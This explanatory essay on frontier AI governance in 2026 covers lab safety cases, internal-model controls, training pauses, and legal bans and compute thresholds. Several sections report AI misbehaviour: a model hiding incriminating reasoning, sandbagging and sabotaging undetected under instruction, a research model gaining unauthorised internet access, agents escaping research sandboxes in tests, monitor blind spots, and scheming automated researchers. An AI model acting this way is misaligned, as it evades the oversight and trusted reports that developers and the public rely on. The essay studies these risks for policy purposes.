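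On 28 September 2026, during a pause in its own training, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved. The main change is in timing, because a laboratory that waits until release to make its safety case has already trained the model, and its staff may have used it for months.

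OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A laboratory can't assume that its next model will behave like the last one, whereas an aircraft maker can often reuse evidence from an earlier aircraft with a similar wing.

In November, OpenAI also said that its safety-case process requires stronger evidence about a model's behaviour throughout training, and that this slows releases, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Slower releases are a real sacrifice for a company. But OpenAI still writes the safety case and decides whether it is convincing, and a safety case is reliable only if sceptical people review it.

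### Models that only the laboratory uses

Staff usually work with a model before the public does, and some models are never released. An internal model can be more dangerous than a released one because it often has wider access. OpenAI said in November that its employees can connect an internal model to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, and that this access increases the risk.

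The rules for internal models have been less complete than the rules for products. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that they get around human oversight. On that wording, the assessments would not cover the theft of an unreleased model or its misuse by an employee. The Preparedness Framework's rule on safeguards during development fills part of the gap, but only for models at the Critical level.

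OpenAI tightened its controls during 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, sets out defence in depth for three stages: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour after release. Staff must now run an alignment evaluation before anyone in the company uses a model like Astra, and a bad result can block its use. OpenAI's training environments for frontier models no longer connect to the live internet.

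The company has also built a "control room" that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. It acts on the computers that run the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't written its own off switch. The 35 seconds starts only when somebody gives the command, so the total delay also includes the time it takes to notice the misbehaviour, which could be days.

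The monitoring therefore matters more than the switch. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

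### Automated alignment research

Laboratories increasingly use AI to build better AI. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, asks whether frontier models, which already contribute to the development of their successors, could do as much to speed up alignment research.

By August, Anthropic had encouraging results from using automated researchers for one kind of safety work, fixing alignment failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave them ten failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards). The automated researchers proposed training methods and data, tested the results and tried again. They had to improve a model's scores on several safety tests at once while keeping it good at ordinary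 tasks.

Because this design gives the system its test scores after every attempt, the system may learn to pass the tests without fixing the underlying problem. The researchers therefore tried the best methods on safety tests they had kept out of the process, and on Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They also applied the methods to larger models.

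Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports improvements on all ten alignment failures. On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the "safety gap", while human researchers closed 20%. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those used during the search. Anthropic says the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, while Chen and colleagues say only that the fixes "largely" preserved them.

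These are strong results for a narrow kind of problem. The comparison with people covers one failure out of ten, and it depends on how much time and computing power each side had. More importantly, the study covered failures that public tests can already measure. An automated researcher can try hundreds of fixes for sycophancy because a test immediately shows whether each one worked. Nobody has an equally good test for whether a model would betray its developers in a situation it has never encountered.

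*Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats this problem of evaluation as central. People can check a piece of research by examining the result, or they can decide to trust the process that produced it. Automated researchers can help improve both kinds of check, and according to the essay there is a huge amount of useful experimental work for them to do. Evaluation becomes harder if the automated researcher is scheming, meaning that it pretends to cooperate while pursuing other aims. It could then hand over subtly flawed work, and the people checking that work might know less about the subject than the AI does.

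### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and a second AI system, the monitor, can read it for signs of trouble. If a model writes that it plans to hide a mistake, the monitor can alert somebody before the model does so. Reading the chain of thought is one of the few ways to learn why a model acts as it does, and it works only as long as the text reflects the model's real reasons.

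OpenAI reported in September that chain-of-thought monitoring had become less reliable with its new model, Astra. Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in innocent-looking text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the fuller technical document, which calls the decrease "substantial".

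The finding about deliberate underperformance matters for safety frameworks as well as for monitoring. Capability tests are only valid if the model is trying. A model that could hide its ability undetected could score below a threshold and avoid the safeguards that the threshold should trigger. Astra did this under instruction, so the result shows that it can do so but is no evidence that it would choose to.

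OpenAI also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. Astra was better at staying within the limits its operators had set. On this evidence, Astra behaves better than Sol but is harder to monitor.

The two findings are not fully separate, though, because the number of flags depends on how much the monitor notices. With invented figures, suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's. If *m* is Astra's true rate of misbehaviour as a fraction of Sol's, half as many flags means

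0.6 × m = 0.5 × 0.9

so m is 0.75, and the true improvement is a quarter instead of a half. The real effect may be much smaller. OpenAI's monitors look at a model's actions as well as its reasoning, and the evasion appeared mainly when testers asked for it. But a safety case that used the low number of flags as evidence of good behaviour, and the monitor as a second line of defence, would be counting partly on the same thing twice.

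Some critics worried more about later models than about Astra itself. OpenAI had used looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more of their thinking before writing anything. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. A laboratory that keeps its models' reasoning readable gives up some efficiency, and it has less reason to do so if its rivals don't.

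### Pledges to pause

A safety framework constrains a laboratory only if the laboratory will stop when the rules require it. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge. The news site Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

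A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops and the others carry on, the less careful ones will soon have the most capable models, and the world may be no safer. But the condition excuses the company when a pledge would matter most. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. With gaps that small, a company can nearly always say that its lead is not significant.

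The newsletter Transformer covered the change under the headline *The end of voluntary pauses*. As a prediction, that was wrong within six months.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced the first of its pauses on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, after the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities. Its largest planned run remained on hold so that the company could "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and Astra came out six days later.

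Anthropic also stopped some of its work that summer. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted cyber evaluations with outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The company contained the incident and suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI made repairs. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI said it found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their actions from its monitors.

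OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after that 11-day pause, and announced this on 23 October. For three weeks, anyone outside the company who relied on its public statements would have thought training was still suspended.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. This is perhaps the best evidence that a laboratory's own tests can change a commercial decision, since the model was close to release and no customer had yet used it when the fault was found.

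In the most recent case, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

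Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 security problems that it discovered in its own systems, and its most sensitive models now have restricted computing clusters. Before adopting a major new training technique, it will also assess whether the technique makes a model harder to monitor, which is the sort of check Astra's critics had wanted.

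These cases count against the view that laboratories never stop, but they have limits. The completed pauses of known length lasted two weeks or less, OpenAI's followed an incident, and each company decided for itself what to suspend and when to resume. Anthropic's delay is longer and came before any accident, nine months after the company had dropped its pledge. Written promises may therefore be a poor guide to whether a company will pause.

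### Laboratories as their own judges

The companies say that stopping sets them back against competitors. OpenAI says that it lost ground by pausing in September, and that it did so without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay when the gaps between competitors are so narrow.

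A simple comparison shows how this can distort a decision. Let p be the probability that carrying on causes a disaster, H the cost of the disaster to everybody, s the share of that cost that falls on the company, and D the cost to the company of a delay. A company that looks only at its own accounts will stop if

p × s × H > D

Suppose p is 1%, H is $100 billion, s is 5% and D is $500 million. The expected harm to everybody is $1 billion, twice the cost of the delay. The company's share is only $50 million, so it carries on. People who run laboratories may well care about more than money, and some of these pauses suggest that they do. But they also estimate p themselves, and it is easy to settle on a low estimate when a high one would cost the company $500 million.

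Anthropic's answer to this problem is a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a careful practice is feasible and the others come under pressure to copy it. Amodei says he asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this effect is real and usually good. But he objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set the example, which encourages its rivals to go faster as well. That acceleration is not justified if the example is, as he thinks, "woefully inadequate".

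California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made harsher charges against OpenAI in a lawsuit. He alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that the company puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The release of Astra and the shelving of its successor are conflicting evidence on the second allegation.

Safety methods may also fall behind the models, a problem that better motives would not solve. The day after OpenAI announced its August pause, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company considered its safety framework outdated and was rewriting it. The framework's highest cyber threshold was about to apply for the first time. Monitoring has become harder as models have improved. Automated research might narrow the gap, but the same tools also speed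 up work on capabilities. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that risk prevention needs time to catch up.

OpenAI's latest proposal tries to link the two. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that their safeguards are good enough each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. For the first level, the proof would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Shared standards would also reduce D in the inequality above, because a careful company would lose less ground to its rivals.

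OpenAI favours measuring capability with perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower figure is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its models' progress on the measure, but InfoCom reports that the figures come from the company's internal code and that nobody outside the company can check them.

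## Government prohibitions

A laboratory that pauses can lose ground to rivals that carry on, as OpenAI complained after its September pause. A government can reduce that disadvantage by banning the same conduct at every company under its jurisdiction.

A prohibition is a legal rule that forbids an act outright, though people also use the word "ban" for weaker measures. The differences are clearest when each measure applies to the same case, here a model that can find unknown flaws in the software that runs a power grid.

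| Measure | What it means for this model | What officials must know before any harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Nobody may release it | That the model has this ability |
| Licence | Nobody may release it until a regulator approves | Enough to judge the application |
| Duty to disclose | The company may release it, but must publish its test results | Whether the company has published them |
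| Liability | The company may release it, but must pay for damage it causes | Nothing |
| Voluntary pledge | The company has promised to withhold it, and can change its mind | Nothing |

Licences and prohibitions differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. A company that needs a licence must satisfy the regulator before it acts, so doubt counts against the company. Under a prohibition, the company decides for itself whether its conduct is lawful, and the government has to prove a breach. When the facts are hard to establish, a prohibition may therefore stop less than a licensing requirement would, even though it sounds stricter.

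Some measures fall between these types. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). A request like this gives officials time to study a model, whereas a licensing authority could also refuse permission to release it.

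### What a workable ban needs

The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests is a useful model. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. France and China did not sign, and both went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

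A workable prohibition therefore has to meet five conditions:

1. The law defines the forbidden act clearly enough for a company to know in advance whether it is about to commit it.
2. The act has an observable trigger, preferably one that appears before the harm does.
3. Somebody has the access and skill to verify what happened.
4. The penalty deters.
5. The law reaches the people who might break it, including those abroad.

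The definition also has to be public, because a company can't reliably follow a rule it hasn't read. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met leading AI companies in August 2026 to end confusion about the regulation of frontier models, but kept the resulting rulebook private. Smaller laboratories were unhappy about this.

Whether a penalty deters depends on the chance of getting caught as well as on its size. If q is the probability that a company is caught and punished, F the fine and G what the company gains by breaking the law, a company that looks only at money will obey if

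q × F > G

Suppose a company would gain $500 million by breaking a prohibition to avoid a delay, and has a 20% chance of getting caught. The fine has to exceed $2.5 billion for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. A fine of 7% of annual turnover reaches that figure only for a company with a turnover of about $36 billion or more. Better inspection can deter as much as heavier fines, because doubling the chance of getting caught halves the fine needed.

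### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains probably the most extensive set of AI prohibitions in force. Article 5 originally listed eight practices, which have been illegal since February 2025:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to similar effect;
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in ways that are unjustified or unrelated to it;
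- predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime;
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education;
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation;
- live face recognition and similar identification by police in public places.

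Several prohibitions have exceptions. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition to look for a missing person, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a serious crime. Police normally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority first. The Act as a whole does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

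Two more bans took effect in December 2026, bringing the total to ten. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* puts them all in the same penalty tier, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But none of the ten concerns a model's ability to attack computer networks, help design a weapon or escape its operator's control. Nearly all forbid a use, or the sale of a product for that use. The ban on face databases comes closest to forbidding anyone to build something dangerous. The Act also does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market.

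This pattern has a practical explanation. A person who loses a job because of an emotion detector can complain, and a court can examine what the employer did. But a dangerous ability inside an unreleased model has no victim yet, and perhaps nobody outside the laboratory knows about it.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

The newest bans show that legislators can write detailed prohibitions for AI, but that making them work is hard. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has forbidden AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

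The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), whose preamble explains the ban's scope, added the ban to the AI Act. A provider breaks the law if it offers a system intended to make the forbidden material, or if it offers, without reasonable and adequate safeguards, a system with a different purpose that can foreseeably and reproducibly make such material. Users break the law only if they set out to make the material, not if they get such an image by accident.

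The preamble also lists what remains legal. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban on intimate images, and in an emergency doctors may use medical images of a patient who cannot consent. Police may generate abuse material for an investigation where national law allows it, and testers may check whether a system complies. Most importantly for frontier AI, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images.

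Treating the lack of safeguards as part of the offence could also work for other dangers. A similar law might forbid releasing a model that foreseeably helps people build biological weapons unless its safeguards are adequate. Under the Omnibus, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. That test would be harder to apply to weapons, because the best available filters may still let too much through.

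National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the new bans. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court. On the bans' first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were stopping the spread of nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It did so under a separate law on online platforms. Questioning the platforms is a sensible way to extend the bans' reach, because an app's developer may be anonymous and far away, while Apple and Google have offices and a lot of revenue in Europe.

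NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to say that enforcement has failed, but their continued availability does show the weakness in the deterrence formula. A fine of €35 million would ruin a small website, yet its owner may ignore the threat if q is close to zero.

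### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models. The Commission has sole authority over them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

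This power lets the Commission ban one model at a time. It is more flexible than Article 5 because legislators did not have to describe every dangerous capability in advance. It also creates uncertainty, since a company cannot tell from the law exactly which model the Commission would restrict.

The European Commission can verify compliance more easily than is possible under most rules, because it can obtain access to the model, including its source code. Its power to order a model withdrawn or recalled also applies to American companies that want to sell in Europe. However, a developer ordered to withdraw a model from the European market can still use it internally in California, and a recall achieves little once people have downloaded the weights. The power is only four months old, so its effect on companies is still unclear.

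### The deployment ban that New York dropped

New York came close to a general ban on releasing dangerous models. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The act defined this as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by an AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

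The ban did well on some of the five conditions. Deployment is visible, and the law would have covered any large developer that released a model in New York, wherever it was based. The difficulty was the word "unreasonable". Courts can apply it to drivers and doctors because generations of cases have established what reasonable care involves, but nobody had settled this for developers of frontier models. The company would have made the first judgement, and the state's attorney general could have challenged it only with evidence that the company mostly held.

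The bill's fines were also low, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Even a guaranteed fine would not have deterred a company that stood to gain $500 million and cared only about money, though bad publicity and later lawsuits might have.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version follows California's law, which relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. It drops the deployment ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's legislature passed a bill with a comparable ban in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

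Under a duty to disclose, a company can publish an accurate account of a serious risk and then release the model anyway, though supporters of the change could reasonably argue that a clear duty is better than a vague ban that nobody can enforce.

### The White House Accord

The federal government took a softer approach. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models internally and to have a team check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

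In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which is a fair description of the legal position. The companies agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, but the accord sets no point at which they must stop training or withhold a model. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also establishes no government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

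Unlike Trump's "super intelligence" accord, a law would also bind companies whose leaders did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

The accord now at least has deadlines. On 3 December officials met the six companies, which agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, although missing that date would not break any law. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" convene the board committees by the same date.

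Voluntary pledges can still acquire some legal force. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name* (2026) that they can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent could ask why the developer lacked controls that its main competitors had accepted. Such comparisons might eventually establish the standard of care that the RAISE ban lacked.

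### Who may legislate in the United States

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. American states have tried to regulate AI themselves, and the federal government has spent the past year trying to override them. Under the rule of pre-emption, a valid federal law displaces conflicting state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

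In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one before any court ruled on challenges to the original.

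Only Congress can settle the matter by statute. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state ban on deploying dangerous models might survive under that wording because it falls outside those three areas, though a company would surely contest this.

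Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November 2026 elections. On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning the bill's restriction into a floor, so that states could exceed the federal rules but not fall below them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version adds disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. The published outlines describe no ban on dangerous models. The Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, has asked for a government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which would be closer to a ban.

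The case for a single national rule is strongest for frontier AI, because a model released in one state is available in all of them. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, complains of state laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do so. Some defenders of state authority partly agree. The National Governors Association wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks and states to keep control of uses in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

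The danger is that Congress removes the states' power to regulate AI without using its own. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If Congress overrode state laws for three years and set only weak federal rules, no American legislature would be able to respond quickly to a new danger.

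### Red lines, superintelligence and a draft treaty

Campaigners have proposed much broader prohibitions. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Its organisers suggested possible limits, including bans on AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without human approval. The signatories did not commit to a particular list, which made it easier to gather support from people who disagree about the details but postponed defining the limits. In early December 2026, less than a month remained before the deadline, which is very little time to negotiate a treaty.

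Some proposed prohibitions would be much easier to verify than others. Governments could define a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and check compliance fairly well, because only a few states have such weapons and each has a formal chain of command. A ban on self-replication would be harder because a system that starts a second copy of itself to share the work may be doing its job. The law would have to distinguish ordinary copying from an attempt to escape control.

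The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. It defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition fails as a legal trigger because nobody could confirm that a system meets it until somebody had built the system. The statement also does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

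The signatories could reply that a short public statement sets a goal and that lawyers can draft the rule later. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. On that reading, the proposal is closer to a licensing requirement that nobody can yet meet.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, proposed a draft treaty in November 2025. It uses numerical limits on computing power rather than a test of whether a system is superintelligent. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require countries to monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster of computers more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also forbid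 research that makes superintelligence easier to build.

Of the three proposals, MIRI's does best on definition, trigger and verification, but it would have the most serious drawbacks. Its training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below the scale at which companies train frontier models, so it would halt useful work along with dangerous work. Inspectors would learn commercial and military secrets. The research ban would be particularly hard to verify, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. The agreement's reach depends on both the United States and China joining, and the draft lets members take action against countries that try to build superintelligence anyway.

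### An inspector at a training run

Suppose a law forbids training above 10²⁶ operations, and an inspector visits a data centre to find out whether a run is about to cross that line. She can start with the company's plan. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of tokens (pieces of text) in training. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the plan itself breaks the law.

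An inspector who doesn't trust a developer's training plan can count the chips. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 29 days. This gives the inspector weeks of warning, and a site that size draws too much electricity to hide easily. The same arithmetic explains MIRI's limit on clusters, since sixteen chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

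Even with inspections, a company could evade a limit on training compute by splitting a run among several sites or claiming that the chips were serving customers. It could also train an old model further and report only the new operations. Inspectors would need records from every site and a rule that counts all of a model's training from the beginning.

A bigger problem is that the line itself goes out of date. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If a dangerous ability takes C₀ operations today, then after t months it takes

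C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁵ after about 27 months. Epoch's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the tenfold drop could take from 17 to 47 months. After five years at the central rate, the ability would take about 1/180 as many operations as today. Legislators could lower the threshold on a schedule, but each reduction would cover more small companies and more harmless models. A finished model can also gain new abilities without further training if it has better tools or more time to reason.

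The inspector could instead enforce a limit on capability, such as a ban on models that can break into well-protected systems without human help. This targets the danger directly, but she has to predict what the model will be able to do when training ends. Developers can forecast fairly accurately how well a model will predict text, but specific skills are harder to forecast. She could test saved copies during training. Anthropic's original 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing adjusted for efficiency gains). A model might still exceed the limit between tests, or hide its ability, as Astra could when testers told it to.

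Even a good test may not give a regulator grounds to stop a training run. Suppose one large run in 20 would cross a prohibited line, and an early test flags 90% of those runs and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, the test flags 45 of the 50 that would cross the line and 95 of the 950 that would not. Only 45 of the 140 flagged runs, or 32%, would cross it. If the law requires the regulator to show that a breach is more likely than not, it can't stop any run on this test alone. If the law lets it stop every flagged run, it stops about two runs that would have complied for each one that would not.

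A compromise is to use computing power to decide which runs to inspect and a closer examination to decide which to stop. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 for using compute as an initial filter in this way. The EU already does part of this by presuming that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. A law could also let the inspector order a short pause on weak evidence and a permanent halt only on strong evidence. The companies' own pauses in 2026 suggest that a two-week pause is tolerable.

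### Slow definitions, thin verification and borders

Legislators work much more slowly than laboratories. The Commission's guidelines on the nudification ban were still a draft when the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027, even though the ban concerns a harm that almost everyone can recognise. OpenAI released Astra about four weeks after preliminary evidence emerged that it might have critical cyber abilities.

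Governments can also pass bans too hastily. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the new bans through the wrong process when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. A government could avoid both delay and haste by letting a regulator issue temporary bans that lapse unless the legislature confirms them.

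The United States has not settled its basic vocabulary for AI. A September executive order told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter note that the order imposes no obligations on private parties and does not specify whether the draft will be public. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force has told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). To learn of a dangerous run through these reports, officials still depend on the company to recognise and admit the problem.

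Even a clear ban is less effective if the banned activity can continue abroad. EDRi points out that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal inside the EU. A national ban on training might likewise move the work to another country, although the machines are harder to move than the staff. Frontier training needs large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Export controls on those chips are the closest existing measure to a ban on building dangerous capability, but governments designed them to hold back rival countries, and they do not limit what a laboratory in California may train.

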